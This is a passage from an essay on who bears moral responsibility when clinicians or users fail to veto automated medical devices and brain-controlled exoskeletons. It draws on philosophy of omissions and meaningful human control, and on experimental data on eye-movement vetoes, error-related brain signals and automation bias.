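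If a clinic tells a father to "keep an eye on" his daughter's insulin pump, he may think he only has to respond to alarms, while the clinic assumes that he also checks her glucose before bed. If nobody told him about the bedtime check, it is hard to say that he broke a promise by going to sleep without doing it.

Even when someone has a clear duty, it is not fair to blame them for failing to fulfil it if they had no fair opportunity to do so. This idea comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Nayfeld's *Criminal Responsibility* summarises his rule as allowing the state to punish only people who broke the law, had certain capacities and had a fair opportunity to obey. Hart's *Legal Responsibility and Excuses* lists conditions that excuse a person from punishment, including unconsciousness and mistakes about the physical consequences of one's movements.

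According to Pomona College's *Hart's Combined Theory*, Hart thought that excuses rest on justice and that society can fairly enforce its laws only if people have a chance to avoid punishment. He was therefore not persuaded by the objection that people would take more care if no excuse ever worked. A hospital that disciplined staff for every missed alarm might make them more vigilant, but it would still be unfair to a nurse who was out of earshot on an errand the hospital had given her.

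Fair opportunity also covers cases that the four conditions miss. Imagine a night nurse in charge of two ventilated patients in separate rooms. Both machines fail at once, and each patient needs her at the bedside within a minute. She runs to one, and the other is injured. She knew about the second patient, could have saved him and was in full control of herself, so she meets the conditions for responsibility with respect to him. But she could not have saved both. If anyone is to blame, it is probably whoever left her alone with two patients who might need her at the same time.

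The philosopher David Brink bases his theory of responsibility on fair opportunity. Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, thinks the theory cannot account for people who don't know they are doing wrong. The father who went to bed is an example. He was capable of checking his daughter's glucose and had the opportunity, but he didn't know he was supposed to.

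Greenberg, in *What Does It Say About Me?*, discusses a different weakness in Hart's account of negligence. The account explains how a careless person could have taken care, but not why her failure to do so reflects badly on her. The nurse on her phone put her own amusement ahead of her patient. A nurse who was watching conscientiously and missed a two-second warning may also have been capable of seeing it, but it is much less obvious that her lapse reflects how much she cares. I expect most people would blame her less, if at all.

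### The rescuer and the sharks

Failing to use a veto is an omission, and philosophers have long argued about when people are responsible for omissions. Fischer (1986), in *Responsibility and Failure*, imagines that a man called Jones sees a child struggling in the sea. Jones believes he could easily save the child but decides not to bother, and the child drowns. Unknown to Jones, sharks between the beach and the child would have eaten him before he got there. Fischer concludes that Jones is responsible for not trying to save the child, but not for failing to save the child, because he couldn't have succeeded.

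Another of Fischer's cases is closer to that of a medical device. Smith sees a mugging from his window and decides that calling the police is too much trouble. He doesn't know that somebody has cut his telephone line. Fischer holds Smith responsible for not dialling, but not for failing to reach the police.

The cut line changes what Smith is responsible for, but not how much blame he deserves, because he made the same choice, for the same selfish reason, as he would have made with a working telephone. Fischer compares two drunk truck drivers who run a stop sign, only one of whom hits a pedestrian. He thinks they are equally to blame, and that in an ideally fair system both would pay the same amount into a fund for the victim.

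In 1986 Fischer explained these verdicts by the principle that nobody is responsible for failing to do what they could not have done. Other philosophers then found cases that seem to contradict this principle. Suppose there are no sharks, but a scientist is monitoring the man's brain and would have blocked any intention to rescue the child. The man never considers a rescue, so the scientist does nothing. The man could not have saved the child, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without the scientist there.

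Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, therefore replaced the principle but kept his verdict on the sharks. The new theory, which he developed with Mark Ravizza, relies on guidance control. A driver who steers her car to the right has guidance control of the turn even if, unknown to her, a fault would have sent the car right whatever she did. Guidance control depends on how she actually produced the turn, so she can have it without having had any alternative.

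The theory has two stages for an omission like Jones's. First, the process that led to his decision must be responsive to reasons, meaning it would have led him to act in at least some situations where he had good reason to. Second, the outcome must depend on how he moves his body. Jones passes the first stage because he could have responded to the child's need and chose not to. He fails the second because the child would have drowned even if he had dived in. The man with the scientist passes both, because the scientist played no part in his decision and nothing in the water would have stopped him.

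### The disconnected button

Now suppose a technician has secretly disconnected the stop button on a closed-loop infusion pump. The pump starts delivering too much of a drug. The nurse sees this and believes the button would stop the pump, but she is about to go on her break and leaves the problem for the next shift. The patient is injured.

On Fischer's view, she is responsible for not trying to stop the pump, but not for the injury. The conditions in Sterz and colleagues lead to the same result, because the dead button was a pseudo-option. She could choose whether to press it, but she had no causal power over the overdose. She deserves as much blame as a nurse who ignored a working button, and her employer has the same reason to discipline her. But it is false that the patient was hurt because she didn't press it.

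Unlike the sharks, though, which would have ended the rescue, the dead button would have ended only the nurse's first attempt. If she had pressed it and seen the pump still running, she could have clamped the tube. If there was time for that, the injury did depend on what she did, and she is responsible for it after all. The same point matters in a case that Fischer takes from the philosopher Alison McIntyre. A forest ranger decides not to light a backfire to stop an advancing blaze, unaware that his fuel tank is empty and his matches are wet. He escapes responsibility for the spread of the fire only because McIntyre stipulates that he had no other way to stop it.

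The nurse's responsibility is less certain if the button is connected but a software fault would lock it as soon as anybody pressed it. Fischer and Ravizza discuss a parallel case in which the sharks are in a pen and a villain will release them only if the rescuer enters the water. They hold the rescuer responsible for not saving the child, because the sharks stayed locked up and Fischer and Ravizza's test does not count a release that never happened. By the same reasoning, the nurse would be responsible for the injury.

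Clarke (2011) disagrees in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*. The rescuer would have failed either way, so it shouldn't matter whether the sharks were already loose. Clarke suggests that a person is responsible for an omission only if she would have been able to do the thing if she had intended to. Under this test, the nurse isn't responsible for the injury if the button was dead all along or would have locked when she pressed it. She could still be responsible if the button was dead but an engineer in a control room would have seen her press it and reconnected it at once. Clarke's test seems better suited to machines, because it would be strange if a nurse's responsibility for an injury depended on whether a circuit broke just before or just after she touched the button.

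The test has critics. *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions* sets out an argument that there is no principled difference between the loose sharks, the penned sharks and the scientist who would have blocked the decision. On this view, if the rescuer is not responsible in the first case, he isn't responsible in the others either. Clarke sees a difference, because the man in the scientist case would have succeeded if he had formed the intention.

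None of this helps a nurse who could have stopped the pump but had good reason to think she couldn't. Suppose the technician told her the button didn't work, then repaired it without telling her. *Inability, fallibility, and the positive case for PAP* (Storrs-Fox, 2025) describes a slow runner who lets a thief escape, not knowing that a drug in his tea has made him very fast. Storrs-Fox finds it plausible that the runner isn't responsible for failing to catch the thief. The nurse has the same excuse, provided she looked for another way to stop the pump.

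### Control by someone other than the supervisor

The theory of meaningful human control considers everyone who designed, deployed or used the system, not only the person holding the veto. The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. According to Veluwenkamp's *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022), its purpose is to specify the kind of control that avoids responsibility gaps. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) develops the idea from Fischer and Ravizza's work and argues that having a human present is not enough, since that person might only press a button by reflex when a light comes on.

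They propose two necessary conditions. The tracking condition says that the system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts, and would behave differently if these were different. They illustrate the need to respond to relevant facts with image-recognition software that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It gave the right answers only because most of the wolves in its pictures were standing in snow, so it would have mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf. Anaesthesia software could make a similar mistake if electrical noise from surgical equipment resembled brain activity.

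*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a system can track people's immediate reasons perfectly and still fail to track their more distant ones. The software might hold the brain-activity reading exactly where the anaesthetist set it but fail to keep the patient unconscious, which was her reason for choosing that setting.

Ordinary tracing looks for an earlier choice by the same person, and the tracing condition extends this search to other people. It requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may legitimately hold her to account for its effects.

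By the standard in Sterz and colleagues, the wearer of an implanted defibrillator isn't responsible for a shock because she can't veto it. But the device may still be under meaningful human control if it responds to the right features of her heartbeat and the cardiologist who programmed it understands its limits and accepts responsibility for the settings. The lack of a usable veto therefore doesn't necessarily mean that no one is responsible.

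The two accounts can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose an anaesthetist sees that her patient is waking, knows what to do and could do it, but her hospital has wrongly assured her that only the manufacturer is accountable for what the software does. She meets all three of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for responsibility, but she may fail the tracing condition because she isn't in a position to understand that others will hold her to account. If the engineers assume that anaesthetists bear the responsibility, nobody may meet the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar gap in the military, where programmers know a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, while commanders feel responsible but overestimate what the weapon can do.

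The first verdict is more convincing for the anaesthetist. She knowingly let a patient wake up during an operation, and a mistake about who would have to answer for it is a poor excuse. The tracing condition is more useful for judging the hospital and the manufacturer, who let two groups of people each think the other was responsible.

The tracking and tracing account is less useful as a practical test because, according to *Meaningful human control* (2021), these are high-level requirements and nobody had yet specified the general properties a system needs to meet them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want somebody in the chain to be able and motivated to prevent harm, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes the task as building systems whose risks are morally acceptable. Finding a culprit is not the main aim of either.

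### An anaesthetist and a loose electrode

An anaesthetist is supervising software that delivers propofol, a sedative, through a syringe pump. The software adjusts the dose according to the patient's brain activity. The patient has also had a muscle relaxant, so he cannot move. An hour into the operation, an electrode on his forehead works loose, and the reading makes him appear more deeply unconscious than he is. The software cuts the propofol. The patient wakes up and feels the surgery, but cannot tell anyone.

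In the simplest version, the screen shows a poor-signal warning, and the patient's pulse and blood pressure climb for several minutes. The anaesthetist knows what this means and can take over the pump with two taps. She agreed to supervise, has trained on the machine and has no other patient. If she keeps chatting to a colleague instead, it is fair to blame her for what the patient suffers.

Suppose instead that she lacks fitting intentions. She reads the signs correctly but leaves the software running because she is collecting uninterrupted automatic cases for a research paper, and intervening would spoil the series. Sterz and colleagues warn about such role conflicts. Her supervision does not help the patient, but she is fully responsible and deserves more blame than the anaesthetist who was chatting.

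Suppose instead that she lacks epistemic access. The software shows a normal signal, and a heart drug keeps the patient's pulse and blood pressure steady. She checks the screen as often as anyone could ask and has no reason to suspect a problem, so she isn't responsible for his waking. The engineers are the ones to question, since they may have known that a loose electrode can look like deep sedation and could have added a warning.

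In a third variant, she notices the problem at once but cannot prevent the harm. The touchscreen has frozen, the pump does not respond, and the backup drugs that should be in the room are missing. A colleague fetches some, but by then the patient has been awake for four minutes. She did what she could, so nothing she did or failed to do at that point makes her responsible. If she had noticed the problem and not tried to help, she would be like Jones on the beach, provided that trying could not have got the drugs there sooner.

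Finally, she may lack self-control. If she has the first seizure of her life just as the patient's pulse begins to rise, and sits motionless for two minutes, nobody would blame her for not stepping in. It is harder to judge an anaesthetist whose mind wanders in the third hour of an operation that has needed nothing from her. By Sterz and colleagues' standard, she is excused if a normal person couldn't have stayed attentive either. Whether a normal person could have is a question for psychologists rather than philosophers.

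### Can we blame her for taking the job?

A critic might reply that the anaesthetist is responsible despite these excuses, because she chose to supervise the software knowing that screens freeze and people lose concentration. On this view, her responsibility dates from when she accepted the role, even if she was helpless when the electrode came loose.

Some earlier choices can make a person blameworthy for a later failure they could no longer avoid. Storrs-Fox gives the example of someone who jumps into a pit at 8:55 to avoid having to help a friend at 9:00. At 9:00 he can't help, but that doesn't excuse him. An anaesthetist who turns off the alarms so that she can read in peace is in much the same position if she then misses a problem they would have signalled.

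A person can also be to blame for failing to check the equipment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss airliners with a system that automatically steers away from collisions unless the pilot overrides it. The pilot has a duty to make sure beforehand, in person or through others, that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked and didn't, he may be responsible when he later cannot act. Likewise, if the anaesthetist with the frozen screen skipped a routine check that would have revealed the missing drugs, she is partly to blame for the patient's four minutes awake.

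In each of these cases the person did something wrong before the emergency. Simply accepting the role is different, and in several situations blame cannot be traced to it.

The most common excuse is that the person could not reasonably have foreseen the harm. Storrs-Fox describes a driver who hits a pedestrian after the pedestrian suddenly runs into the road. The driver could have taken another route that morning, but had no way of knowing that it would matter. The anaesthetist who had her first seizure has the same excuse. She has it even if she knew that something might go wrong some day, because every supervisor knows that.

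Tracing also fails if accepting the role was the right thing to do. *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (van Inwagen, 2025) defends the view that a person is responsible for what she has done only if, on some occasion, she was able to act otherwise. The anaesthetist meets this condition because she could have refused to use the software. But meeting it isn't enough to make her responsible, and being able to refuse doesn't mean that she should have. In the Japanese trial of automated anaesthesia, the software outperformed anaesthetists working in the usual way. If that holds for her patients, refusing would have exposed them to more risk, and she can hardly be at fault for choosing the safer method.

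Her acceptance also does little to justify blaming her if it was uninformed or if she had no real choice. If the manufacturer wrongly told her that the software detects every loose electrode, she didn't know she would have to watch for them when she agreed to supervise the device. Blaming her can also be unfair if someone else interfered. Storrs-Fox borrows a case from the philosopher Carl Ginet in which someone slips a reaction-slowing drug into a driver's coffee, and she can't brake in time for a pedestrian. Although the driver chose to drive, the person who drugged her is to blame.

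Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that when an operator cannot meet the conditions for responsibility through no fault of her own, responsibility may lie with others involved with the system, such as its designers or maintenance staff. They add that designers must not make it unreasonably hard for users to check the system beforehand.

Blame is hardest to assign when a supervisor knows from the start that the job is impossible. A manager might ask an anaesthetist to watch the software in four operating theatres at once. If she agrees without protest, knowing she will miss things, she shares the responsibility for what she misses. If she objects and the manager insists, she may still agree because otherwise nobody would be watching the four patients. Most of the blame then belongs to the manager, who knew she couldn't do the job and gave it to her anyway.

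## Can a veto be given quickly and reliably enough?

Even an attentive supervisor who has taken on a manageable job can fairly be blamed for a missed veto only if she had time to give it. She has to notice that something is wrong, decide to step in and give the signal, and the device has to register the signal and stop, all before it does harm. Sometimes she has to act well before the harm would occur. The wearer of an insulin pump has to suspend it before it delivers too much insulin, which may be half an hour before her glucose becomes dangerous.

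An anaesthetist usually has minutes to intervene, so the second or two she needs to reach a switch hardly matters. A brain-controlled hand can close in a few seconds, so even a short delay in giving the veto matters. Clausen and colleagues considered a similar case when they suggested that a user could override a robotic arm with an eye movement. Their co-author Surjo Soekadar had already helped to build such a veto and co-authored all the eye-movement studies described below, so this evidence comes largely from one circle of researchers.

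### How an eye movement stops a robotic hand

Witkowski, Cortese and colleagues (2014), in *Enhancing brain-machine interface (BMI) control of a hand exoskeleton using electrooculography (EOG)*, tested the veto on a motorised frame that opens and closes the wearer's fingers. To close the hand, the wearer imagines grasping something. This weakens a rhythm of 8 to 15 cycles per second over the part of the brain that controls movement, and electrodes on the scalp pick up the change. Software checks the signal every tenth of a second and closes the hand for as long as the rhythm stays weak. But the rhythm can also weaken when the wearer doesn't intend to move, which makes the hand start to close.

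The wearer can stop the hand from closing by looking as far as possible to the left or right. The front of the eyeball is electrically positive compared with the back, so a full sideways glance changes the voltage between two electrodes at the outer corners of the eyes. The researchers set a threshold for this voltage beforehand, while the wearer practised looking left and right. When the voltage crosses the threshold, the software overrides the brain signal, stops the closing movement and reopens the hand fully. The stop command therefore doesn't depend on the brain signal that the software has just misread.

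Twelve healthy volunteers tried the exoskeleton with and without the veto. A green square on a screen meant "close the hand" and a red square meant "keep it still". Each colour appeared 24 times in random order, for five seconds each time. The researchers counted a safety violation whenever the hand closed more than a quarter of the way during a red square. They reasoned that most everyday objects are narrower than three-quarters of an open hand's span, so a hand that stopped before that point would not yet be squeezing them.

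With brain control alone, violations occurred in 45.9% of the red-square trials, and the hand closed by 36.1% on average when it should not have moved. With the veto, these figures fell to 10.1% and 12.3%. The volunteers could still close the hand on purpose about as well as before.

According to a figure caption in the article, the hand exceeded the 25% threshold "only once" when the veto was available. This seems to contradict the violation rate of 10.1% of red-square trials, which would be about 29 violations across the 12 volunteers. The figure shows movements averaged across all participants, so the caption probably means that only one averaged point was above the threshold. The text also gives 28% as the furthest the hand closed during a red square with the veto. If that number comes from the same averages, some individual movements probably went further. The 10.1% rate is the better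 guide to safety because a user's fingers are exposed to individual movements.

### What the seconds add up to

The exoskeleton took five seconds to close fully, so a continuous unintended movement would pass the 25% mark after 1.25 seconds. Processing and transmitting a brain signal took about 0.125 seconds. If the eye signal took equally long, a volunteer had about 1.1 seconds to see the hand move, decide to stop it and look far enough to one side. A hand that closed in two seconds would be more practical for picking things up, but it would pass the 25% mark after half a second and leave the wearer less than 0.4 seconds. A manufacturer can therefore make a veto useless just by speeding up the device.

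In *Feasibility and Safety of Bilateral Hybrid EEG/EOG Brain/Neural–Machine Interaction*, Nann, Peekhaus and colleagues (2020) measured how long people take to stop a closing hand. Eight healthy people and four men with tetraplegia (paralysis affecting the arms and legs) controlled two exoskeletons shown only as pictures on a screen. When an instruction to stop appeared, they had to glance sideways. The healthy participants took 0.92 seconds on average and the men with tetraplegia 0.78 seconds. These averages aren't directly comparable because the tests differed. To avoid overtaxing the men, the researchers tested their stopping in a separate block that used only eye commands, whereas the healthy participants had to pick the stop instructions out of a mixed sequence.

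The researchers' safety limit was two seconds, the time an on-screen hand took to close completely. Everyone met it except one of the men with tetraplegia, who averaged 1.47 seconds but took more than two in some trials. The limit is far more lenient than the 25% rule of Witkowski and colleagues. The table applies both stopping times to hands that close at different speeds, counting from when the hand starts to close.

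| Time to close fully | 25% closed after | Left for the person | Closed after 0.92 s (healthy average) | Closed after 1.47 s (slowest participant's average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 1.25 s | 1.13 s | 18% | 29% |
| 4 s | 1.00 s | 0.88 s | 23% | 37% |
| 2 s | 0.50 s | 0.38 s | 46% | 74% |

By the 25% rule, the average healthy participant would stop the two slower hands in time. The hands on the screen closed in two seconds, and she would stop one only after nearly half of that movement.

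Averages also hide the slow responses that cause harm. The slowest participant's times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.24 seconds. Nann and colleagues suggest that either his eye-movement threshold was set badly or he wasn't paying attention to the task. The difference matters for blame, because in the first case he may have looked sideways at once without the software registering it, while in the second he may have been careless. A log that recorded only when the hand stopped would look the same in both cases, so the data recorder that Clausen and colleagues recommend would need to store the eye signal itself.

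### How often does the signal get through?

Even a prompt veto fails if the device doesn't detect it. Crea, Nann and colleagues (2018), in *Feasibility and safety of shared EEG/EOG and vision-guided autonomous whole-arm exoskeleton control*, had seven healthy men drink from a cup using a camera-guided exoskeleton on one arm. A glance to the right started some of the movements, and a glance to the left returned the system to its starting state. In the calibration trials, the software detected 94.3% of the eye movements the men made when instructed. It also registered an eye movement in 5.7% of the cases where none had been requested. Detection from the brain signal was much less accurate, with 64.7% hits and 17% false alarms.

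At that rate, the device would miss about one deliberate glance in 18. A second glance would reduce the chance of failure to about 0.3% if the two attempts were independent. But it could take another second, which the user may not have, and a loose electrode would cause both attempts to fail.

False alarms matter too, because stopping a device can cause accidents. The hand in the 2014 experiment opened when it registered a veto. If its wearer looks round at someone coming through the door while holding a cup of tea, the hand may register a false veto and drop the cup. A more sensitive threshold would catch more real vetoes but cause more such accidents. An engineer could make the hand freeze instead of opening, but then a real veto would leave it clamped on whatever it had wrongly grasped.

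Crea and colleagues call a reliable veto critical for everyday use, but say they did not study how reliable different vetoes are in daily life. They note that by 2018 people with tetraplegia had already used a hand exoskeleton with an eye-movement veto to eat and drink outside the laboratory. In *Hybrid Brain/Neural Exoskeleton Enables Bimanual ADL Training in Routine Stroke Rehabilitation*, Colucci, Vermehren and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of veto with five stroke survivors. The software correctly classified 100% of the eye-movement trials and 83% of the brain-signal trials. The eye signal reached half its full strength 0.74 seconds after a cue. All five patients then performed ten everyday two-handed tasks in their first session.

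These numbers are better than those from 2018, but they come from calibration runs with at least five trials per condition. If each patient made only five eye movements, 25 successes in a row would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about one in nine. The researchers didn't time vetoes during the everyday tasks. They explain that self-paced control is hard to score because there is no cue to measure from.

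The newer system also uses the same eye movement, a sideways glance, for several commands. A glance switches brain control on when the device is idle, stops the hand while it is closing, and opens it again afterwards. A light shows which state the device is in. A user who glances twice in alarm could stop the hand with the first glance and open it with the second.

Other researchers have tried a method that doesn't rely on the eyes. In *Real-Time Decoding of Movement Onset and Offset for Brain-Controlled Rehabilitation Exoskeleton*, Mitra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had eight healthy young people start and stop an arm exoskeleton using only scalp recordings. Participants kept imagining the movement while the arm travelled towards a target, then imagined stopping it when they judged it was close. They succeeded in stopping it in 66% of attempts in the first live session and 63% in the second.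 In about a fifth of attempts the software produced no result in time, and in the other failures it misclassified the signals as an intention to continue. The arm then continued into a foam target.

This kind of veto is also slow by design. The software classified each moment using the last second of brain activity, and the evidence for stopping had to stay above a threshold for another quarter of a second. When Mitra and colleagues replayed their recordings with a better correction for signal drift, the software distinguished stopping from continuing much more accurately, but they have not yet tested this live. For now, a stop command that fails one time in three gives a user some causal power over the arm, but hardly enough to justify blaming her when it keeps moving.

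*Engineering Neural Interface Materials for Brain–Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 review, recommends judging brain-controlled exoskeletons by response delay and false-trigger rate as well as how accurately they decode intentions. For a veto, one would also want to know how long the slowest response in a hundred takes.

### Users who cannot give the signal

Eye movements suit many paralysed people because severe spinal cord injuries often leave these movements intact, but they don't suit everyone. Of the 24 stroke survivors recruited for *The Berlin bimanual test for stroke survivors (BeBiT-S)* (Vermehren, Colucci and colleagues, 2025), nine did not complete the session with the brain-controlled hand. One couldn't move their eyes horizontally, three couldn't follow the control scheme, and the others dropped out for reasons such as exhaustion, lack of time or a poor fit.

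So four of the 24 could not have used this veto even in a quiet room with researchers helping them. People with advanced motor neurone disease can lose all control of their eyes, and they are among those who could gain most from a BCI. A company could offer them a stop command based on brain activity, which would have the failure rates just described, or slow the device down and give a caregiver a switch. The caregiver then becomes the supervisor and must be close and attentive enough to act within the same few seconds.

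### Why a rare surprise takes longer

In all these experiments, participants knew that they would soon have to give a command. The volunteers in the 2014 study saw a red square when any hand movement would be wrong, so they had made the decision before the movement began. They used the eye signal in about 61% of trials, which made it routine. Nann and colleagues displayed an instruction to stop, and participants in the 2026 exoskeleton study chose when to give the command.

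Suppose a woman at home is talking to a friend while her robotic hand holds a paper cup, and the hand begins to tighten. She has to see or feel that something is wrong, realise that she didn't cause the movement, and judge whether it will stop by itself. Then she has to remember, perhaps for the first time in three months, that a sideways glance stops it. The published stopping times leave out most of these steps, so they are closer to the best case than to a typical response. Practice could make a regular user quicker than a volunteer in her first session, but she gets less practice as decoding improves because there are fewer errors to stop.

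A better test would introduce faults without warning over several weeks of ordinary use. Researchers could limit the hand's force so that a missed veto did no damage, and report both how many faults users failed to stop and how long they took, on average, to stop the others. Without such a test, a company that says its users can stop the hand within a second is relying on results from people who were waiting to stop it.

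### The point of no return

Besides vetoing a device's mistakes, a user may want to cancel an action she began herself. Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015) investigated how late people can do this in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review that covers the experiment in detail, describes it as a duel between a person and a computer. Ten people could win a point by pressing a button on the floor with one foot while a light was green, but they lost a point if they pressed it after the light had turned red.

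The computer had learned to recognise each person's readiness potential, a slow change in brain activity that can begin more than a second before a voluntary movement. When it detected one, it turned the light red to try to pre-empt the movement. Electrodes on the calf recorded when the muscles became active.

If the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before the muscles became active, people almost never moved. If it turned red later, they couldn't help starting to move, but they sometimes stopped before pressing the button. *Probing for Intentions* reports a cutoff of about 130 milliseconds, estimated with a different method. The brain can therefore be preparing a movement for most of a second while the person can still cancel it.

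A BCI can respond faster if it acts on the first signs of an intention, but the robotic arm would then move while the user could still have changed her mind. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* advises against triggering critical actions this way for that reason. The review adds that the point of no return probably varies from one movement to the next, and that it may be impossible to tell when it has passed in a particular case. So an engineer can't simply program the arm to wait until that moment.

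Bob's robotic arm punched someone during an argument. According to *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet thought that a person who feels an urge to hit somebody can consciously veto it, and that this ability preserves at least part of our moral responsibility. With his own arm, Bob might have felt the urge and held back. If the robotic arm strikes at the first trace of the urge, he has no chance to veto it, and it makes little sense to blame him for not doing so.

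Reimer notes in *What does it mean to inhibit an Action?* that many critics objected to Libet's picture of the veto as an immaterial will intervening in the brain. The timing result doesn't depend on that picture, but it may not apply to Bob's case. Pressing a button in a game is an arbitrary choice, and *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites experiments suggesting that the readiness potential may be absent before more deliberate decisions.

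A person can also adjust her own movement at the last moment, after it has become inevitable. Crea and colleagues argue that no BCI can offer this, because the brain's typical response to a device's error appears about 300 milliseconds after the person detects it, which is too late for such an adjustment.

### Error signals as an automatic veto

That response might itself serve as a veto. When people notice an error, whether their own or a machine's, the electrical activity on their scalp changes in a characteristic way. Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026), in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, describe a dip about 80 milliseconds after the error and a larger rise between 200 and 500 milliseconds. This error-related potential occurs without effort or intention. A robot that detected it could stop before the person had decided to do anything, which would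 save the time needed to decide and signal.

The 13 articles that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed all report laboratory work, with average detection accuracies between 54% and 87%. In one, researchers studied whether the signal could trigger an emergency stop when an industrial robot arm crushed or dropped an object, but they analysed the recordings afterwards and didn't use them to stop the arm.

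In most of the experiments, the robot made a programmed mistake in 20% to 35% of trials. This makes detection look more useful than it would be with a device that rarely errs. Suppose a detector is right 87% of the time, both when the robot errs and when it doesn't. In 1,000 movements with 300 errors, it would stop the robot correctly 261 times and wrongly 91 times. With only 10 errors in 1,000 movements, it would stop the robot correctly about 9 times and wrongly about 129 times. More than nine in ten stops would then be mistakes, and a user would soon want to switch the detector off.

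The signal also depends on the person's state of mind. In one reviewed study, it was weaker when participants had to do difficult mental arithmetic while controlling a robot. In another, it shrank as some participants got bored in the second half of a long task. Yasuhara and Nambu (2025), in *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control*, say that little is known about how well software can detect the signal when people do several things at once. An automatic veto may therefore be least reliable when the user is too busy or too bored to give a deliberate one.

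Electrodes inside the brain give a clearer signal. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* (Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues, 2026) describes work with four men with spinal cord injuries who had implants in the part of the brain that controls movement. The researchers trained software to recognise the brain activity that accompanied a cursor moving away from its target. This activity changed at least 80 milliseconds before the cursor visibly went wrong, perhaps because the men could see that it was about to. In live tests with three of them, the software cut the cursor's speed to 30% whenever it detected an error. One man improved on every measure, and another completed more trials successfully. The third was already succeeding nearly every time, so he had less to gain. All three found the task easier.

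Slowing a device is milder than stopping it, and could be combined with a deliberate veto. Suppose the same method slowed a robotic hand that normally takes two seconds to close. At 30% of its speed from the start of an unwanted movement, the hand would take about 1.7 seconds to close by a quarter, instead of half a second. The average healthy participant in the 2020 study could have stopped it in that time. A false alarm would also do less damage, since the hand would briefly slow instead of dropping a cup. So far this is only a calculation, because Gontier and colleagues tested their method on cursors and simulated devices, and the software was far from perfect and needed recalibrating every day.

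### Whose veto is it?

If software decodes a veto from brain activity that the user didn't deliberately produce, it isn't obvious that she has vetoed anything, but arguably she has. The signal comes from her own perception that something is wrong, as a flinch does, and it may express what she wants sooner than a considered decision could. One of the men with implants said of the version with error detection, "I felt I had better control of the cursor." Sterz and colleagues would normally credit a worker with self-control even if he hits a stop button by reflex.

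The worker, however, knows what the button does, can practise pressing it, and can decide to keep his hand away from it. A BCI user can't produce an error signal on purpose when she sees a child in front of her wheelchair, and she may not be able to withhold one either. *Suppress Me if You Can* reports an experiment on whether people can reduce another brain signal, the readiness potential. Participants saw the size of the signal after each movement and tried to find a way of moving that made it smaller, but the researchers found no evidence that they could. Error signals might be easier to control, but these studies provide no evidence of that.

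An error signal can also appear when nothing harmful has happened, because it responds to events the person didn't expect. In one of the studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, the signal seemed to reflect how unpredictable a robot's movements were. A worse problem is that the signal may not appear when a harmful movement is expected. If Bob wants to hit someone and the arm carries out the movement, nothing unexpected has happened, so there may be no error signal to stop the punch. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the process isn't responsive to the reasons that make hitting people wrong.

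A user can still adopt an automatic veto as her own by choosing to have it, as a driver chooses a car with automatic emergency braking, and she is then answerable for that choice. If she turns it off because the false stops annoy her, and the arm then injures a visitor, someone could trace the injury to that decision. But if she leaves it on and the software fails to detect an error, she hasn't omitted anything, because there was nothing for her to do. The people to question are those who built the detector and decided how much the device should rely on it.

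## Can clinicians tell in time that an automated device is going wrong?

An anaesthetist or intensive-care nurse usually has a switch within reach and minutes to act, which is longer than a person usually has to stop a closing robotic hand. Her difficulty is noticing that a device has stopped working well after hours or months without trouble. Until she notices, she lacks epistemic access to the fault, and it may be unfair to blame her for leaving the device running.

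### Four ways to miss a fault

People often say that clinicians "rely too much" on automation. The FDA separates four problems that this phrase runs together.

A tired junior doctor shows automation bias if he reads a machine's diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, at the top of a heart tracing and prescribes a blood thinner without looking at the tracing. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the machine's incorrect atrial fibrillation diagnoses, leading to unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases. The bias can also lead a clinician to do nothing because the system didn't prompt her. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* classes this as an error of omission. Omission is the bigger worry with a closed-loop device because the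 device acts without waiting for the clinician.

Complacency means checking less often, or less carefully, because the device seems trustworthy. For example, a nurse might check a patient's automated blood-pressure infusion every ten minutes in her first week using it, but only once an hour by her third month. Even if she reads the screen critically each time, a fault that begins just after a check can continue for nearly an hour before she sees it.

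Loss of situational awareness is a weaker grasp of what the patient and the device are doing. An anaesthetist who has doubled a patient's noradrenaline by hand over 20 minutes to keep his blood pressure up starts to suspect bleeding. If software doubled the dose, she may know only that his blood pressure is normal, even if she is attentive and sceptical.

Skills degrade more slowly. Suppose an intensive-care unit has used automated ventilation for two years, and a patient arrives with asthma too severe for the software to manage. The doctor sees the problem at once and switches to manual control, but she does it badly because she has not set a ventilator by hand for months.

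These differences affect who is to blame. The junior doctor could have read the tracing, so it is usually fair to criticise him. The doctor with the asthma patient can't recover a lost skill by trying harder that night, and if her hospital never gave her a chance to practise, it is more to blame than she is. Researchers have studied the four problems very unevenly. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that few studies mentioned the loss of skills or of situational awareness, and that none had tested them systematically over time. Most of the numbers below therefore concern automation bias and alarms.

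### Automation leaves people the hard cases

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why these problems tend to occur together. She was writing about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft, but her argument fits a hospital well. Designers automate whatever they can specify and leave operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Operators no longer do the routine work that kept their skills fresh, and they take over only when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

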